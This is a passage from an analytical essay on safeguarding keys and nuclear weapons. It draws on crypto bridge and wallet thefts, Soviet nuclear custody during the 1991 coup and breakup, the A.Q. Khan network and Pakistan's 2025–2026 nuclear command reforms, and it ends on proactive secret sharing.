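The best evidence is for spending limits, and it comes from a failure at Ronin in August 2024. A faulty upgrade to Ronin's bridge set the number of votes needed to approve a withdrawal to zero, according to the security firm Halborn. The bridge's limit on each transaction still worked, and an automated trading program took the most that the limit allowed, about 4,000 ether and 2 million digital dollars. The loss was about $12 million of the more than $850 million in the bridge, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats*. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after someone spotted the problem, and the program's operators returned the money for a $500,000 reward. A hostile thief might have kept withdrawing until the pause, so a limit on each day's total is safer than a limit on each transaction.

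A delay between approval and payment gives people time to notice a mistake. Check Point Research studied a theft of about $50 million and concluded, in hindsight, that delays on sensitive operations, along with monitoring, might have stopped it. A delay is useful only if somebody is watching. A one-day delay would have done little for Ronin in 2022, when nobody noticed the missing money for six days. Delays are more practical for a cold wallet than for one that pays customers around the clock. They would be especially useful for transactions that change who controls a wallet, since these are rare and seldom urgent.

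An independent display might have prevented the Bybit theft. Each signer would check the transaction on a second device running software from a different supplier, and refuse to sign if the two displays differed. There is little direct evidence of how often this works, but it addresses the cause of the theft.

The second device has to be trustworthy too. Thieves took at least $86 million from users of more than 300 Ledger hardware wallets, small devices that store keys offline, according to White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*. Ledger said the devices appeared to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip and antenna that sent the owner's secrets to the thieves. In a two-of-three wallet with devices from three unrelated suppliers, tampering by one supplier would have exposed only one key.

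Using different software can limit the damage in the same way. The attack on THORChain did not work against the blockchains for which the network used another type of signature. THORChain is now considering vaults that need two signatures based on different cryptography. A thief would have to break both, but the risk of lock-out would also increase.

### When the money can be recovered

Companies can sometimes undo part of the harm. Sky Mavis used its own money and a $150 million investment to reimburse Ronin's users. After the Binance theft, Donnelly reports, about 44 percent of the money was frozen, because the issuers of some digital currencies can block stolen funds. The thieves still held $3.33 billion in currencies that nobody can freeze. When the exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million in September 2026, issuers froze only $318,000, according to White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for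 $388 million, pauses withdrawals*, although Bitget said it could cover the loss.

An exchange can therefore reasonably accept some risk of theft if it can afford to repay the losses, but the owner of a nuclear weapon does not have that option.

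## Soviet nuclear custody in the coup of August 1991 and the breakup that followed

The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal in August 1991, when several of the officials who controlled it tried to overthrow the president. By the end of the year the country had broken up, and officers guarding thousands of warheads had to decide which government to serve.

### Three briefcases

The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff (the military's central command) each had a briefcase, called a Cheget, that linked him to the nuclear command system. Colonels kept the president's within his reach wherever he went (The World, 2016). He used it to send permission for a launch, but the General Staff then had to send the launch command. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* (1992) compares the president's codes to legal ownership and the military's to possession.

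Researchers disagree about how much the generals could do without the president. Nikolai Sokov, in Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), says the two generals normally used their briefcases only to confer and give advice. They gained the power to authorize a launch if the forces were already on higher alert and the president had been out of contact for a long time. In his account, even the president could authorize a launch only after the warning system had detected an attack, but the journalist David Hoffman thought the president could also order a first strike. Blair concluded that a launch command could technically go out without the president's permission if the General Staff and the rocket forces both agreed.

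The Soviet Union needed a fallback like this in case an enemy killed the president first. But just cutting the president's telephone line could also trigger it, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled his telephone lines and his bodyguards.

The 12th Main Directorate of the Defense Ministry had custody of the warheads in storage and released them to the armed forces when ordered. A rebellious air force unit would therefore have had aircraft but no nuclear bombs.

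### Gorbachev cut off at Foros

President Mikhail Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, on the Crimean coast. On August 20 he was due to sign a treaty giving more power to the Soviet republics. The plotters, led by the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, acted before he could do so, according to the National Security Archive (2011). Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated what the officers responsible for the president's briefcase later told Russian prosecutors:

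- August 18, 4:32 p.m.: All the lines went dead in the guesthouse where three officers were on duty, about 100 meters from Gorbachev's house. The local exchange called it a breakdown.
- About 4:40 p.m.: A KGB general took the senior duty officer, Vladimir Kirillov, to see General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be off, that this would last 24 hours, and that the president knew.
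- August 19, 7:45 a.m.: A duty officer in Moscow told Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose unit ran the briefcases, that a rock slide had cut the line. Boldyrev had heard about the coup on the radio and realized what had really happened.
- About 2 p.m.: On the General Staff's orders, the duty officers left Foros with the briefcase. They flew to Moscow that evening in the president's own plane, after the briefcase's memory had been erased.
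- August 21: The coup collapsed. Gorbachev flew back to Moscow that night and regained his nuclear controls.

The plotters did not have to break a code or overpower the officers. The relief crew had no radio or telephone where they were staying and arrived for their shift on August 19 unaware of the coup. According to The Moscow Times, Boldyrev, in Moscow, had learned of the lost connection soon after 5 p.m. on August 18, asked someone to look into it, and gone home as usual.

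Valentin Stepankov, the chief prosecutor, concluded that the president's briefcase was not essential, and a senior official in the Soviet defense industry said the General Staff could retaliate without the president. Boldyrev told the prosecutors that the whole command system was disabled without the briefcase, but it is hard to believe that he would have gone home on August 18 if the country had been unable to launch its missiles.

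### Whether the plotters could have used the weapons

Yazov held one of the other two briefcases and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, held the other. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Soon after the coup, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that the plotters had seized the president's codes, but later writers gave different accounts of the briefcases.

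| Account | What happened to the briefcases |
|---|---|
| Time | The plotters had the president's codes for 76 hours |
| Moiseyev, in an interview soon after the coup | He changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless |
| Tsypkin | Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two after the president's was cut off |
| Sokov | The other two gained full powers, and Yazov or Moiseyev used one to raise the alert level |

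Moiseyev had an obvious reason to say he had kept the weapons safe. Sokov's version depends on evidence that the plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours on the morning of August 19. A submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines were ready to launch, even those tied up at the pier. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, recalled that staff of the 12th Main Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft and that the crews received codes to arm them.

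Both stories became public 20 years later, and the navigator's appeared in a blog post, so neither is strong evidence. But if the navigator was right, separate custody of the warheads gave no protection, because the custodians obeyed the order. The order also reached his base even though the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup.

According to sources that Tsypkin considers well informed, Shaposhnikov agreed with the rocket forces commander, Yuri Maksimov, and the navy commander, Vladimir Chernavin, to stop the plotters from sending commands to the strategic forces. Maksimov also brought mobile missiles back to their bases. One writer thinks he did this to reassure Washington, and another thinks he wanted to watch the crews closely because the plotters had raised the alert level. After the coup failed, all three commanders had reason to exaggerate their opposition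 to it.

Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize control of the strategic weapons. Blair likewise found strong obstacles to a launch by any one part of the leadership. Another reading is that the plotters had most of what they needed and that a few officers' restraint decided the outcome. The treatment of Gennady Yanaev, the vice president and the coup's figurehead, supports this reading. He was drunk throughout the coup, and his hands shook at his press conference. As Gorbachev's legal successor, he could have received a backup briefcase, but the military had to activate it, and there is no evidence that it did.

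The second reading seems closer to the truth. The barriers would probably have stopped Yazov from launching missiles alone, but they were much weaker against a defense minister, a General Staff and service commanders who all agreed. The commanders could hold back the plotters only because the system required several people to cooperate, and they might not have been able to do so if orders could bypass them, as at Khabarovsk. Nobody is known to have tried to launch anything, so the barriers were never tested.

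The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on September 2 and was not reassured by the answer (National Security Archive, 2021). That month the government took the president's bodyguards away from the KGB, and in December Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, put government communications under another new agency. A plotter would now have needed help from both the bodyguards and the communications agency. In 2003, however, President Vladimir Putin moved the leaders' communications into the agency that guards them. Tsypkin thought it would be hard to cut off Putin's telephone, but one agency was again responsible for both jobs.

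### Withdrawing the short-range weapons

The Soviet government began collecting its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield, well before the coup. In January 1990, during violent unrest in Azerbaijan, bombers arrived at an airfield near Baku to take nuclear weapons to Russia. A crowd of mostly women, children and old men blocked the runway, and the airmen heard that armed men were on their way. The captain of the first bomber fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the fire toward the crowd until people ran, and the bombers took off.

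Sokov heard this in 1991 from a participant who wanted to stay anonymous, and a second source confirmed the outline. He also cites a Russian journalist's report that nationalists attacked a nuclear storage unit nearby and briefly captured its commander. The journalist wrote that the unit held out because it had earlier received orders to dig trenches. Codes and two-person rules did not save the weapons in either story.

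The government then removed tactical weapons from most of the republics. By the spring of 1991, as far as Sokov could establish, they remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last of those in Ukraine left for Russia in May 1992.

Withdrawing the weapons quickly protected them from rebels but made them harder to track. Officers sent warheads to whichever storage site was close or had space, some sites took more than their safe limit, and record-keeping deteriorated. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, said a search had located only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. In 2004 the official who had led the search announced that his team had finally matched the records to the weapons. No credible evidence of a missing warhead has emerged, but nobody seems to have tried to match the records to the weapons before Lebed ordered the search in 1996,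 which is worrying.

### Warheads in Ukraine without the codes

After the breakup, Ukraine still had about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and 44 heavy bombers on its territory. Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase on December 25, 1991. Before using it, he was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan on a special telephone, but they had no way to stop him. The Belarusian leader later said they had used the telephone only once, to check that it worked.

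The former Soviet republics put the strategic forces under a joint command that answered to several presidents, and in practice to none. Shaposhnikov, who led it, and his chief of staff now held the two generals' briefcases. Officers formed assemblies that demanded a say in political decisions. In January 1992 a military conference summoned the leaders of the new states, and Shaposhnikov calmed it only by promising to fight for a united army. A two-person rule is little help when officers no longer have a clear superior and may agree with each other.

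Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted to be able to block a launch from Ukrainian soil. On April 5, 1992, he placed the strategic forces there under his defense ministry's "administrative" command. Administrative control normally means running a unit, including paying, housing and appointing its people. Operational control is the power to order it to use its weapons. The historian Joseph Harahan, quoted in *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*, notes that the new states agreed to create joint forces but soon disagreed about what the two terms meant.

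The distinction was hard to maintain, because officers tend to be loyal to whoever pays and promotes them. Shaposhnikov cabled an order for troops in Russia to swear an oath to Russia, and the cable also went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. By mid-February about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin, near Kyiv, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine instead. Their commander said he refused an order that month to move the bombers to Russia. Officers of the other strategic units in Ukraine took the Ukrainian oath by the end of April.

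In May the staff of two warhead storage units also switched allegiance to Ukraine, and the rest followed by 1993. Ukraine then had the missiles, the bombers, the warheads and the people who looked after them. But it did not have the codes to arm the warheads, and "authority to launch" remained in Moscow, according to an official American history that the Cato Institute quotes. The 12th Main Directorate had also ordered targeting data removed from the cruise missile warheads before their custodians changed sides.

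### How long the locks would have lasted

Ukraine might eventually have gained operational control. A study for its new military in late 1991 reportedly concluded that this was possible in principle. Experts in Russia's rocket forces thought it would take nine months, and senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine could break the codes in six months to a year. Russian officers had an interest in alarming Washington, so their estimates may be too low. But Ukrainian factories had built many of the missiles, and an institute in Kharkiv that designed guidance systems reportedly worked on the problem during 1992. Ukraine also held the warheads and had plenty of time to work on them.

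Codes were only part of Ukraine's difficulty in using the weapons. The Ukrainian study noted that the long-range missiles could not hit Moscow because it was too close, and that using them against targets in Russia would require new targeting data. Ukraine would also have had to learn how to maintain warheads and make new ones. According to an unconfirmed account, a Kharkiv physics institute asked a Russian weapons laboratory for its maintenance manuals in December 1991 and received them because the laboratory's staff still considered the request routine. The study advised against trying to become a nuclear power.

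*Inheriting the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history by Mariana Budjeryn, shows how Russia benefited from Ukraine's inexperience. Yeltsin said of the republics' leaders, "they don't know how things work". In NTI's *Risky Business*, Budjeryn says that Ukraine inherited a large share of the Soviet arsenal but had neither operational control nor the nuclear fuel industry needed to sustain an independent weapons program. Her position falls between two arguments made since Russia's invasion, that Putin would not have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine and that the weapons were never Ukraine's to give up.

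By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for economic help and security assurances. The locks made the weapons useless to Ukraine in the short run, which gave diplomats time to reach an agreement. Ukraine then decided not to spend years trying to get past the locks, because of the cost and American pressure. Sokov warns that another nuclear state might break up when the United States has less money and influence and outside powers support different sides.

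### The theft at Podolsk

Raw nuclear material had no coded lock. Leonid Smirnov worked at the Luch research and production plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he had direct access to highly enriched uranium. In 1992 Russian inflation reached an estimated 2,200 percent and made his salary almost worthless. He had read in the press that such material could be sold for a lot of money.

For five months Smirnov took 50 to 70 grams of uranium at a time, often while his co-workers were on a smoking break, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. The plant's accounting rules allowed for small losses during production, and he never took enough at once to exceed them. The gates had no radiation detectors, and guards did not search employees.

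By October he had about 1.5 kilograms, which must have taken at least 21 thefts, and he set off for Moscow to find a buyer. At the Podolsk railway station he ran into three friends whom the police wanted for something else. The police arrested all four and found the uranium when they searched him.

Smirnov had no accomplice, so a two-person rule that people followed could have stopped him. But his co-workers had got used to leaving him alone with the uranium, and an allowance for normal waste lets a patient thief take a great deal in small amounts. If the plant had added up the losses during each employee's shifts over several months, it might have found a pattern. Soviet officials had worried mainly about foreign spies. Closed borders and a lack of buyers had protected the uranium from thieves, but that protection disappeared with the old economy.

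### Algiers, the Cultural Revolution and Incirlik

Sokolski and Tertrais's book also covers a French case in which one officer's choice mattered greatly. In April 1961, four generals seized Algiers, then under French rule, to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A nuclear device was awaiting a test at Reggan, in the Sahara. General Maurice Challe, one of the four, telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry, and asked him to save the device for the rebels. The government in Paris ordered Thiry to test it as soon as possible.

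Thiry seems to have hesitated for about a day, partly because of the weather and perhaps also to see who would win. As a precaution, an engineer drove the device's core to the test tower in a small Citroën while a guarded convoy traveled empty. Thiry exploded the device at dawn on April 25, a few hours after the rebel generals had given up in Algiers, though nobody at Reggan knew that yet. The yield was about one kiloton or less, far below what was planned.

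Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed these events, doubts that the device was ever in serious danger of capture. Even with Thiry's help, the rebels could not easily have used it as a weapon, because assembling and detonating it required equipment in the test tower. They could have used it for blackmail or to show that they were in charge. Its design limited the harm they could have done with it, but Thiry's decision kept it out of their hands.

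In China, senior leaders and soldiers kept control during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong began in 1966. That September, staff at the main nuclear weapons plant split into rival factions. In October the missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, in a test that some regarded as unauthorized. Mao's nephew led a group that tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons program, had the group intercepted. A regional commander threatened to take over the test site unless Mao restrained the radicals. In March 1967 the government declared martial law in the province where the weapons plant was located and sent the army to take control of the plant.

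Mark Stokes, who wrote the book's chapter on China, thinks this experience helped persuade the leadership to keep most warheads in one mountain complex, under a unit separate from the missile brigades, though he had few records to work with. Fear of a Soviet attack may have been another reason. As of 2013, each missile base held only a few warheads. Central storage protects well against a rebellious missile unit, but it depends on the loyalty of the people at the center, and moving warheads by road or rail exposes them to theft.

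The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 endangered American nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base, in the south of the country. By outside estimates, there were about 50. Turkish tanker aircraft from the base refueled planes flown by the plotters, and the government arrested the base's Turkish commander. It also cut off outside power to the base for about a week, so the Americans relied on generators. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. The Americans kept them in underground vaults and protected them with coded locks, which some American weapons in the region had lacked in 1974.

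## Pakistan's nuclear custody and the A.Q. Khan network

Coded locks and vaults protect finished weapons, but a country can also lose control of the means to make them. From about 1987 to 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan and his associates supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with equipment for enriching uranium. Libya also received a nuclear warhead design. Until 2001, Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's own bombs. Pakistan built most of its present nuclear controls during the last years of his network or after it collapsed.

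### What the network supplied

Khan first took nuclear secrets from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, while working for one of its contractors in the Netherlands in the early 1970s. Centrifuges spin uranium gas fast enough to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Khan saw secret designs partly because his employers asked him to translate them. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan based its first two centrifuges, the P-1 and the faster P-2, on what he brought.

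| Customer | Main years | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to the mid-1990s | P-1 drawings and sample parts, then parts for about 500 P-1s and drawings of the P-2; a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs |
| North Korea | 1990s to about 2002 | Nearly two dozen P-1s and P-2s, special oils, a flow meter and training |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for 200 more; uranium gas; part of an order for 10,000 P-2s; a warhead design |

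The evidence is strong for Iran and Libya, where IAEA inspectors examined equipment and documents. The North Korean figures come from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008. He had a strong motive to blame Khan alone, and no inspector has been able to check his account in North Korea.

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company. By then Khan's network had workshops and agents in several countries, and much of what it sold had never been in Pakistan. Guarding his laboratory more closely would have come too late to stop those sales.

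Coded locks and two-person rules on Pakistan's warheads would not have stopped any of Khan's transfers, because his customers wanted drawings, parts and advice for making their own bombs. Someone can copy a drawing and leave the original in the safe, so an inventory will not reveal the theft. A stolen design also cannot be revoked, unlike a stolen code, which stops working once the weapon is rekeyed. Swiss investigators later found digital warhead designs on computers belonging to a family in the network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could be sure that there were no other copies.

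Divided control could still have helped inside the laboratory. If an official independent of Khan had needed to approve each shipment and foreign trip, Khan would have had to recruit or deceive that person, but no such official seems to have existed.

### Autonomy, secrecy and prestige

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave Khan control of the enrichment project in 1976 and separated it from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. Khan could spend money with little auditing and deal directly with the country's leaders. This arrangement made sense for a project that had to move fast, and it worked.

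Secrecy then made ordinary supervision difficult. Western governments restricted sales of centrifuge equipment, so Khan bought what he needed through front companies and false paperwork, with his government's approval. An odd payment in Dubai or a mislabeled crate would therefore have looked normal to an official who noticed it. Khan could sell equipment through the same middlemen he had used to buy it. Pakistani officials later said that the laboratory's security staff had answered to Khan and had looked for foreign spies and attackers, not for misconduct by the director.

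Khan's prestige also protected him. The government renamed the laboratory after him in 1981, and after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 much of the public regarded him as the father of the bomb. Musharraf removed him as head of the laboratory in March 2001 but made him a government adviser instead of putting him on trial.

Musharraf wrote that he once had an aircraft searched before it left for North Korea, because of a report that it would carry irregular cargo for Khan. The searchers found nothing, and he later heard that somebody had warned Khan's people. If the story is true, Khan was better informed than the officials investigating him.

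### A rogue insider or a state policy

On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed on television and said that the government had never authorized what he did. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let American or IAEA investigators question him directly.

Khan's confession is weak evidence, because it let him avoid a trial and let the government avoid responsibility. In 2008 he withdrew it, saying he had taken the blame for the good of the country and that the army had known of a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. The retraction is not much better as evidence, because he wanted his freedom at the time.

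There are better reasons to think Khan often acted for himself. The sales to Libya made a great deal of money for private middlemen in Europe, Africa and Asia, and it is hard to see what Pakistan gained from arming Libya. No written order for any of the sales has been found. Khan had the means to act alone because he controlled the laboratory, its budget and its foreign contacts.

The case for official complicity is strongest for North Korea. Pakistan bought North Korean missile technology in the 1990s, when it was short of money, and military aircraft flew between the two countries. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, supplied by Khan, in which a North Korean official appeared to describe payments of more than $3 million to two Pakistani generals in return for nuclear help. Both generals denied it, and experts disagreed about whether the letter was genuine. Former American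 officials recalled that General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, had spoken to them about sharing nuclear technology with Iran. Beg denied approving any transfer.

The weight of the shipments also makes it harder to accept the account of Khan as a rogue. Musharraf said that nearly 18 tons of material went to Iran and Libya through Dubai. Some of it must have come from workshops abroad, but the army guarded the laboratory for fifteen years, and it is difficult to believe that no officer noticed any of the rest leaving.

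Official involvement in Khan's sales probably differed by customer. Senior officers very likely knew something about the dealings with North Korea, and some may have encouraged the first ones with Iran, while the dealings with Libya look most like a private business. Requiring a second signature might have stopped a director acting on his own, but if the generals approved of a sale, the second signer would have been one of their subordinates.

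### The command authority and its secretariat

In February 2000 Pakistan announced a National Command Authority (NCA), a committee of ministers and military chiefs that controls nuclear policy and the use of nuclear weapons. Its secretariat is the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), a mainly military organization. The president chaired the NCA under a 2007 ordinance described in Dawn's *President to head Command Authority*. President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chair to the prime minister in 2009, and a 2010 law now governs the arrangement.

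The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) brought the laboratories under central supervision, which ended Khan's autonomy. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former SPD official who says that the division directs weapon development, storage, budgets and operational planning, and controls the movement of all nuclear forces. The same organization also guards the weapons, screens the people who handle them and reports publicly on their safety.

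Screening became more urgent in 2001, when it emerged that two retired nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan that August. Pakistani officials have since described a program that draws on several intelligence agencies to check employees before hiring and every two years afterward. They have not published how many people it removes, although the United States did so for its own program.

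Outsiders can confirm little of this:

| Safeguard | What Pakistani officials or former officials have said | Public evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Separated storage | Staff keep each warhead in three or four parts at different places | No known confirmation |
| Two- and three-person rules | No one handles a weapon or its codes alone, and some steps take three people | No known confirmation |
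| Code locks | A warhead will not arm without the right code | No known confirmation |
| Screening | Checks before hiring and at regular intervals | No published results |
| Guards and fences | The SPD has its own large security force | Bunkers with layered perimeters and armed guards at a site near Wah |

The claim about storage comes from Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of a Pakistani weapons organization, who said in 2013 that staff assemble a warhead "only at the eleventh hour". Kristensen and colleagues point out that most such details come from retired officials speaking in a personal capacity, and that the government has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, which they estimate at about 170 warheads.

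If Mund is right, separated storage works like a rule that requires every share. A thief would have to raid three or four sites, and a rebellious garrison would have only part of a weapon. Separation gives less protection against someone who can order all the sites to release their parts, and it ends once staff assemble the warheads in a crisis. Pakistan has developed a short-range missile, the Nasr, to stop an Indian invasion that its planners expected could begin within two to four days. The Nasr is useful only if its warhead reaches the front in time, so commanders would have a strong incentive to assemble the warhead early.

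If Pakistan's weapons have code locks, Pakistan probably designed them itself. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal but had decided not to share American permissive action links. Pakistan had reason to refuse them anyway, since it could not be certain that an American lock would open whenever Pakistan wanted.

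In 2022 President Biden called Pakistan one of the world's most dangerous countries and said its nuclear controls lacked "cohesion". The Pentagon's intelligence agency had earlier reported that the country was taking steps to improve nuclear security, and the agency's 2025 assessment did not mention security risks. Neither opinion can substitute for inspection, because neither came with evidence that outsiders could examine.

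### Attacks on military bases

Militants have attacked several Pakistani bases, some of which outside analysts link to nuclear weapons.

- **Sargodha, November 2007:** A suicide bomber hit a bus carrying air force personnel near a base with F-16 aircraft, which analysts had thought might carry nuclear bombs.
- **Wah, August 2008:** Two suicide bombers killed more than 60 people at the gates of an ordnance complex. Experts have long suspected that it helps to make warheads.
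- **Army headquarters, Rawalpindi, October 2009:** Gunmen in army uniforms got in and held hostages overnight.
- **Mehran naval base, Karachi, May 2011:** A small group fought for about 16 hours and destroyed two American-made surveillance aircraft.
- **Kamra air base, August 2012:** Nine attackers got inside and damaged a radar plane before troops killed them.
- **Karachi dockyard, September 2014:** Attackers who included serving naval personnel tried to seize a frigate. A military court later sentenced five naval officers to death.

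No attacker is known to have reached a nuclear weapon. The bombings at Sargodha and Wah hit people outside the gates, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the defenses inside. The attacks on Mehran and Kamra tested the fences and the speed of the response, and the fences performed poorly. None of these attacks tested the SPD's inner controls, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that those controls work.

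The dockyard case is the most worrying for divided control because several serving officers joined the same plot and their colleagues did not stop it in time. The navy's ordinary screening is presumably less strict than the SPD's, but the SPD recruits from the same armed forces and cannot easily detect a belief that an officer keeps to himself.

In May 2025 a much stronger attacker, India, fired conventional missiles at several Pakistani bases during a conflict that lasted a few days. Pakistan later sought contractors to repair the runway at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills, where tunnels may hold weapons or missiles. Local videos suggested an explosion in the hills, but India denied targeting them. Strikes like these give a government reason to scatter its weapons or prepare them for use, and either step would put more people within reach of them. Nobody outside Pakistan knows whether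 it took either step.

The NCA may not even have met. The prime minister reportedly called a meeting on May 10, but the defense minister played it down and then claimed the meeting had never taken place.

### A new set of keyholders

Until November 2025 Pakistan had a chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, a four-star officer who sat on the NCA with the heads of the army, navy and air force. He commanded few troops, but his appointment did not require the army chief's recommendation, and the SPD was based at his headquarters in Rawalpindi.

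The 27th Amendment to the constitution made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces (CDF) as well, and abolished the chairman's post. A companion law, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025*, set November 27 as the date of abolition and set out how to fill a new post, Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the appointment. According to The Quint's *Pakistan military restructure puts nuclear command under tight control*, the new command brings together the nuclear forces of all three services.

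General Aamer Raza became the first commander on July 27, 2026 (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office as the first Commander*, 2026). He had been the army's chief of general staff (The Express Tribune, *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC*, 2026). The newspaper reports that the prime minister may reappoint a commander for one more three-year term. The law seems looser, since it also lets the prime minister extend a commander's tenure "from time to time".

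The law on the NCA still named the abolished chairman until August 20, when parliament passed National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026). It makes three changes:

1. Wherever the 2010 law mentioned the chairman of the joint chiefs, it now refers to the army chief who is also CDF.
2. It deletes one member from the list, clause (f).
3. It adds the Commander of the National Strategic Command.

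Clause (f) was almost certainly the army chief's old seat. If the president is removed from the Stimson Center's list of members under the 2007 ordinance and the prime minister becomes chair, the army chief falls at (f). Keeping that clause would have given him two seats.

The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Acts of Parliament* lists the measure as Act XLVIII of 2026, dated August 20, so it is law. It took effect retroactively from November 27, 2025. For eight of the months in between, the authority had neither a chairman of the joint chiefs nor a commander to fill the vacant seat, which is a poor way to hand over control of nuclear weapons even if nothing went wrong.

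A second law that day, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), gives the CDF operational command of all the armed forces and makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser. The cabinet approved it, both houses passed it and the president signed it within a day. Opposition members complained that they had not received copies of the bills, and walked out after their leader asked for two or three days to read them, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026).

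### Counting independent offices

The number of seats on the NCA has not changed:

| | Before November 2025 | After the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Ministers | Foreign affairs, defense, finance, interior | The same four |
| Officers | Chairman of the joint chiefs; heads of the army, navy and air force | Army chief and CDF; heads of the navy and air force; Commander of the National Strategic Command |
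| Seats | 9 | 9 |

The number of independent offices has fallen from five to at most four. The prime minister chooses the four ministers and can dismiss them, so the five civilians count as one office. The four officers used to hold separate appointments, but the commander now owes his post to the army chief's recommendation, so those two also count as one. If the heads of the navy and air force would not defy the army chief, who as CDF now commands their forces, only two independent offices remain. The navy and air force heads have some protection, because the CDF's new power to retire or dismiss personnel excludes officers appointed under the constitution's article on military command.

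The old figure of five was too high, because every chairman of the joint chiefs since 1997 had come from the army, although the law allowed an officer from another service. When the NCA began in 2000, Musharraf was head of the government, army chief and chairman of the joint chiefs, so for its first year and a half the authority had even less independence at the top than it has now.

Critics think the latest change removes a real check. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that Munir gains full command of the SPD. It also says that removing him takes two-thirds of parliament, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister, and that as a five-star officer he has lifetime immunity from prosecution. Asialink's *Pakistan’s military entrenches power* also says that he oversees the new strategic command. Andreopoulos,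 in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, doubts that the prime minister has any serious power over Munir, who gained his position within civilian institutions rather than by overthrowing them, as earlier generals did.

According to Associated Press of Pakistan's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026), the stated purpose of the August law is to make the 2010 law consistent with the amended constitution. This is a fair description of the text, since parliament had to remove an abolished office from the committee and the prime minister remains chair. Some supporters also defend the new structure on its merits. One contributor to South Asian Voices argues that it reduces the risk of accidental escalation caused by divided bureaucracies and restores control over military programs that have escaped oversight. A retired general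 reminded Dawn that in 1971 the navy learned from the radio that Pakistan was at war.

The argument about oversight is partly persuasive, because Khan flourished in a program that no single institution properly supervised. A unified command could more easily stop another laboratory director from selling nuclear technology. It would not help if the person in charge approved of the sale, and fewer people are now in a position to object.

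The critics seem right about the balance of power, though the change is smaller than it would have been in a country where civilians had firmly controlled the weapons. The prime minister still has the authority to order or refuse a nuclear strike, but officers under a single commander, Munir, have the practical ability to carry one out. Munir can recommend a general as nuclear chief but cannot appoint one without the prime minister's approval, so filling the post takes both men, at least as long as a prime minister feels able to say no.

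## Replacing keyholders and surviving cryptographic change

A share of a cryptographic secret is harder to take back than the authority of an office, because a keyholder who retires can keep a copy of the share. Pakistan, by contrast, could end one general's role in nuclear decisions by abolishing his office.

Thieves can also accumulate shares over time, because copied shares remain valid. Suppose any three of seven shares reveal a secret, and each year a thief has a 5% chance of copying each one. The chance of copying at least three within a single year is only 0.38%, but after 20 years the thief has a 94% chance of holding at least three. Raising the threshold to five only reduces this to 51%.

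### Giving everyone new shares

Proactive secret sharing has offered an answer since 1995. The keyholders regularly replace all their shares with new ones for the same secret, then destroy the old ones. Shamir had already noted that a dealer could issue new shares, but proactive sharing needs no dealer, and nobody has to reconstruct the secret.

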